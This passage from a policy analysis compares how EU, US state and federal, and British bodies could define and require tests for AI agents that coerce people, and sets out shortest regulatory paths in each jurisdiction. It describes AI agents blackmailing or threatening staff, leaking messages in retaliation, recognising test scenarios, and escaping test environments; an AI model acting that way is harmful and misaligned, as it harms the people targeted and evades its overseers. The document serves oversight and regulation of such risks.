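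The Panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Panel has to give its reasons, and the Commission may then use its investigative powers but doesn't have to. Blackmail in a few simulated offices might not be concrete enough. If several companies reported that agents built on the same model had threatened their staff, the Panel would have a much stronger case. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which could include unpublished results from blackmail tests.

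### What a European standard would do

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. They write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, and these take legal effect once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas following the Code creates no such presumption.

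If a harmonised standard included a coercion test, a provider could skip it and show compliance in another way. But the provider would then lose the presumption of conformity and have to defend its alternative, which is a strong incentive to follow the standard.

A weak standard could do harm for the same reason. Suppose the standard required only 100 runs of one office scenario. Larkfield could find no threats in those runs even if the true rate of threats was as high as 3%, and the law would presume that it had tested enough. The AI Office could try to rebut the presumption but would start at a disadvantage. Companies supply many of the experts who write these standards, so a weak standard is a real possibility.

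The Act requires the Commission to request standards for the duties on general-purpose models "as applicable". Its original request to CEN and CENELEC, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems and came before legislators had agreed on those duties. It is unclear whether the Commission has since requested standards for general-purpose models. Even if it has, a coercion standard is unlikely soon. The standards for high-risk systems missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the rules that depended on them.

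### NIST and the American states

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidelines but doesn't regulate AI companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under agreements with their developers but can't compel them to take part.

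The centre can, however, pay outsiders to develop tests. SecureBio (2026), which studies biological threats, says the centre gave it an award for biological evaluations before it received its new European contract. The same specialists can therefore design tests for both governments.

State law could give a NIST document on coercion tests some force. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's amended law has the same requirement. If NIST published a guide to measuring threats by AI agents, Larkfield would have to consider how to address it in its framework.

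Larkfield could argue that a voluntary guide isn't a national standard, or explain that it had read the guide and preferred another approach. Neither answer would obviously break the law. But if Larkfield wrote that it followed the guide, California could penalise it for failing to do so.

### Britain's institute and its partners

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself and also buys outside expertise. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract for a fund meant to "massively increase" the institute's stock of evaluations. But the money was for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a coercion test would have to measure a model's propensity to coerce.

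The institute has no power over developers. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic made them itself.

The Commission used to depend on goodwill in the same way. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August 2026. Access also affects what testers can find. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued in comments on the EU's draft enforcement rules that testers can't identify some systemic risks by sending a model messages from outside.

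The international network of AI institutes lets governments share methods. The AI Office was one of three members that tested agents' cybersecurity skills in the network's third joint testing exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). A joint exercise on coercion could show whether different teams get similar results from the same model. It would not bind developers, but if the AI Office endorsed the findings, Signatories would have to take them into account.

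In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and that the companies would allow some independent testing. It adds that enforcement is unclear and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed.

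### Companies or regulators

Some critics fear that companies will control the criteria even when outsiders run the tests. Martino Lena argues that adding experts doesn't solve the problem if they still grade models against standards set by the provider. Better science doesn't solve it either, because no experiment can determine what counts as harmful.

Companies can also gain discretion when a rule becomes optional. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that, in the third draft of the Code, assessing certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". An AI model leaking someone's messages in retaliation is a risk of that kind.

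Others fear that regulators don't know enough to set good criteria. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which had 40 in 2026, and for changes to how the Commission recruits technical talent. Without enough technical staff, a regulator might require a test scenario that every new model recognises. Even Martino Lena, who wants the AI Office to have more control, thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast.

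The AI Office still has some expertise to draw on. Its staff and the Commission's research centre co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without an excessive burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). The Office can also hire contractors, but the field is small, and many people who know how to test frontier models rely on developers for access or work.

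| Body | Power over developers | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Controls its own tests | High | None | Immediate |
| AI Office and its contractors | Can test models and fine companies | Good, but few staff | High | Months for guidance, longer for the Code |
| Signatory Taskforce | None | High | Low | Weeks or months |
| Scientific Panel | Can prompt an investigation | High | High | Depends on the evidence |
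| CEN and CENELEC | Their standards can create a presumption of compliance | Mixed | Moderate | Years |
| NIST and its AI centre | None directly | High | High, but needs developers' cooperation | Months or years |
| New York's new office | Can make rules within the Act | Unproven | High | From 2027 |
| Britain's institute | None | High | High, but needs developers' cooperation | Months |

The argument about expertise is strongest for scenarios and scoring. Larkfield's engineers probably know better than any official how to build a believable inbox. But they have no special knowledge of how much blackmail by an agent is acceptable, and their company profits from a lenient limit. A public authority should therefore set the definitions and limits after open consultation, while specialists write the scenarios. Developers should be able to challenge all of these decisions but shouldn't have the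 final say.

### The shortest path in each jurisdiction

The EU could start without new legislation:

1. The AI Office publishes a short notice on coercive agents, with definitions of the four behaviours and a reporting format.
2. It discusses the notice with the Taskforce and asks the Scientific Panel to comment.
3. Signatories take the notice into account in their next risk assessments, and either run a test or explain in their Model Reports why they haven't.
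4. Contractors meanwhile build private scenarios for the AI Office.
5. If a company's explanation is poor, the AI Office requests more information and then, if necessary, tests the model itself.

A company that refused to run a test would therefore risk having the AI Office run one. The Office may find it harder to test models that developers haven't released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the recent hacking incidents have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

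New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office could then propose a reporting form with a heading for extortion, take public comments for at least 60 days, and adopt the form. To make the test itself compulsory, the office would need another rule on what frameworks must contain, and developers could challenge that rule in court.

California has no office that could set the criteria, so the quickest way to make them compulsory is the legislation that Governor Newsom wants. Legislators would have to make sure that its baseline standards covered unprompted extortion. If the bill fails, the state will depend on NIST publishing a guide and developers promising to follow it.

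In Illinois, the quickest route is for a developer to promise a coercion test that its auditor can check. Audits don't begin until 2028, so legislators have time to require the test explicitly.

The federal government could get a voluntary test sooner than a compulsory one. NIST's centre could agree a method with a developer and use it during the 30 days of early access that the president's June order allows. The White House's accord with the companies could also lead to a voluntary test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", so they may not cover threats, but the companies could choose to add threats to the standards. For a compulsory test, Congress would have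 to pass a bill, and the new regulator would then have to write the rules.

Britain's institute could design a coercion test now and run it on any model whose developer agreed. If a developer refused, the institute could test the public version of the model or give its method to the AI Office, which can require testing.
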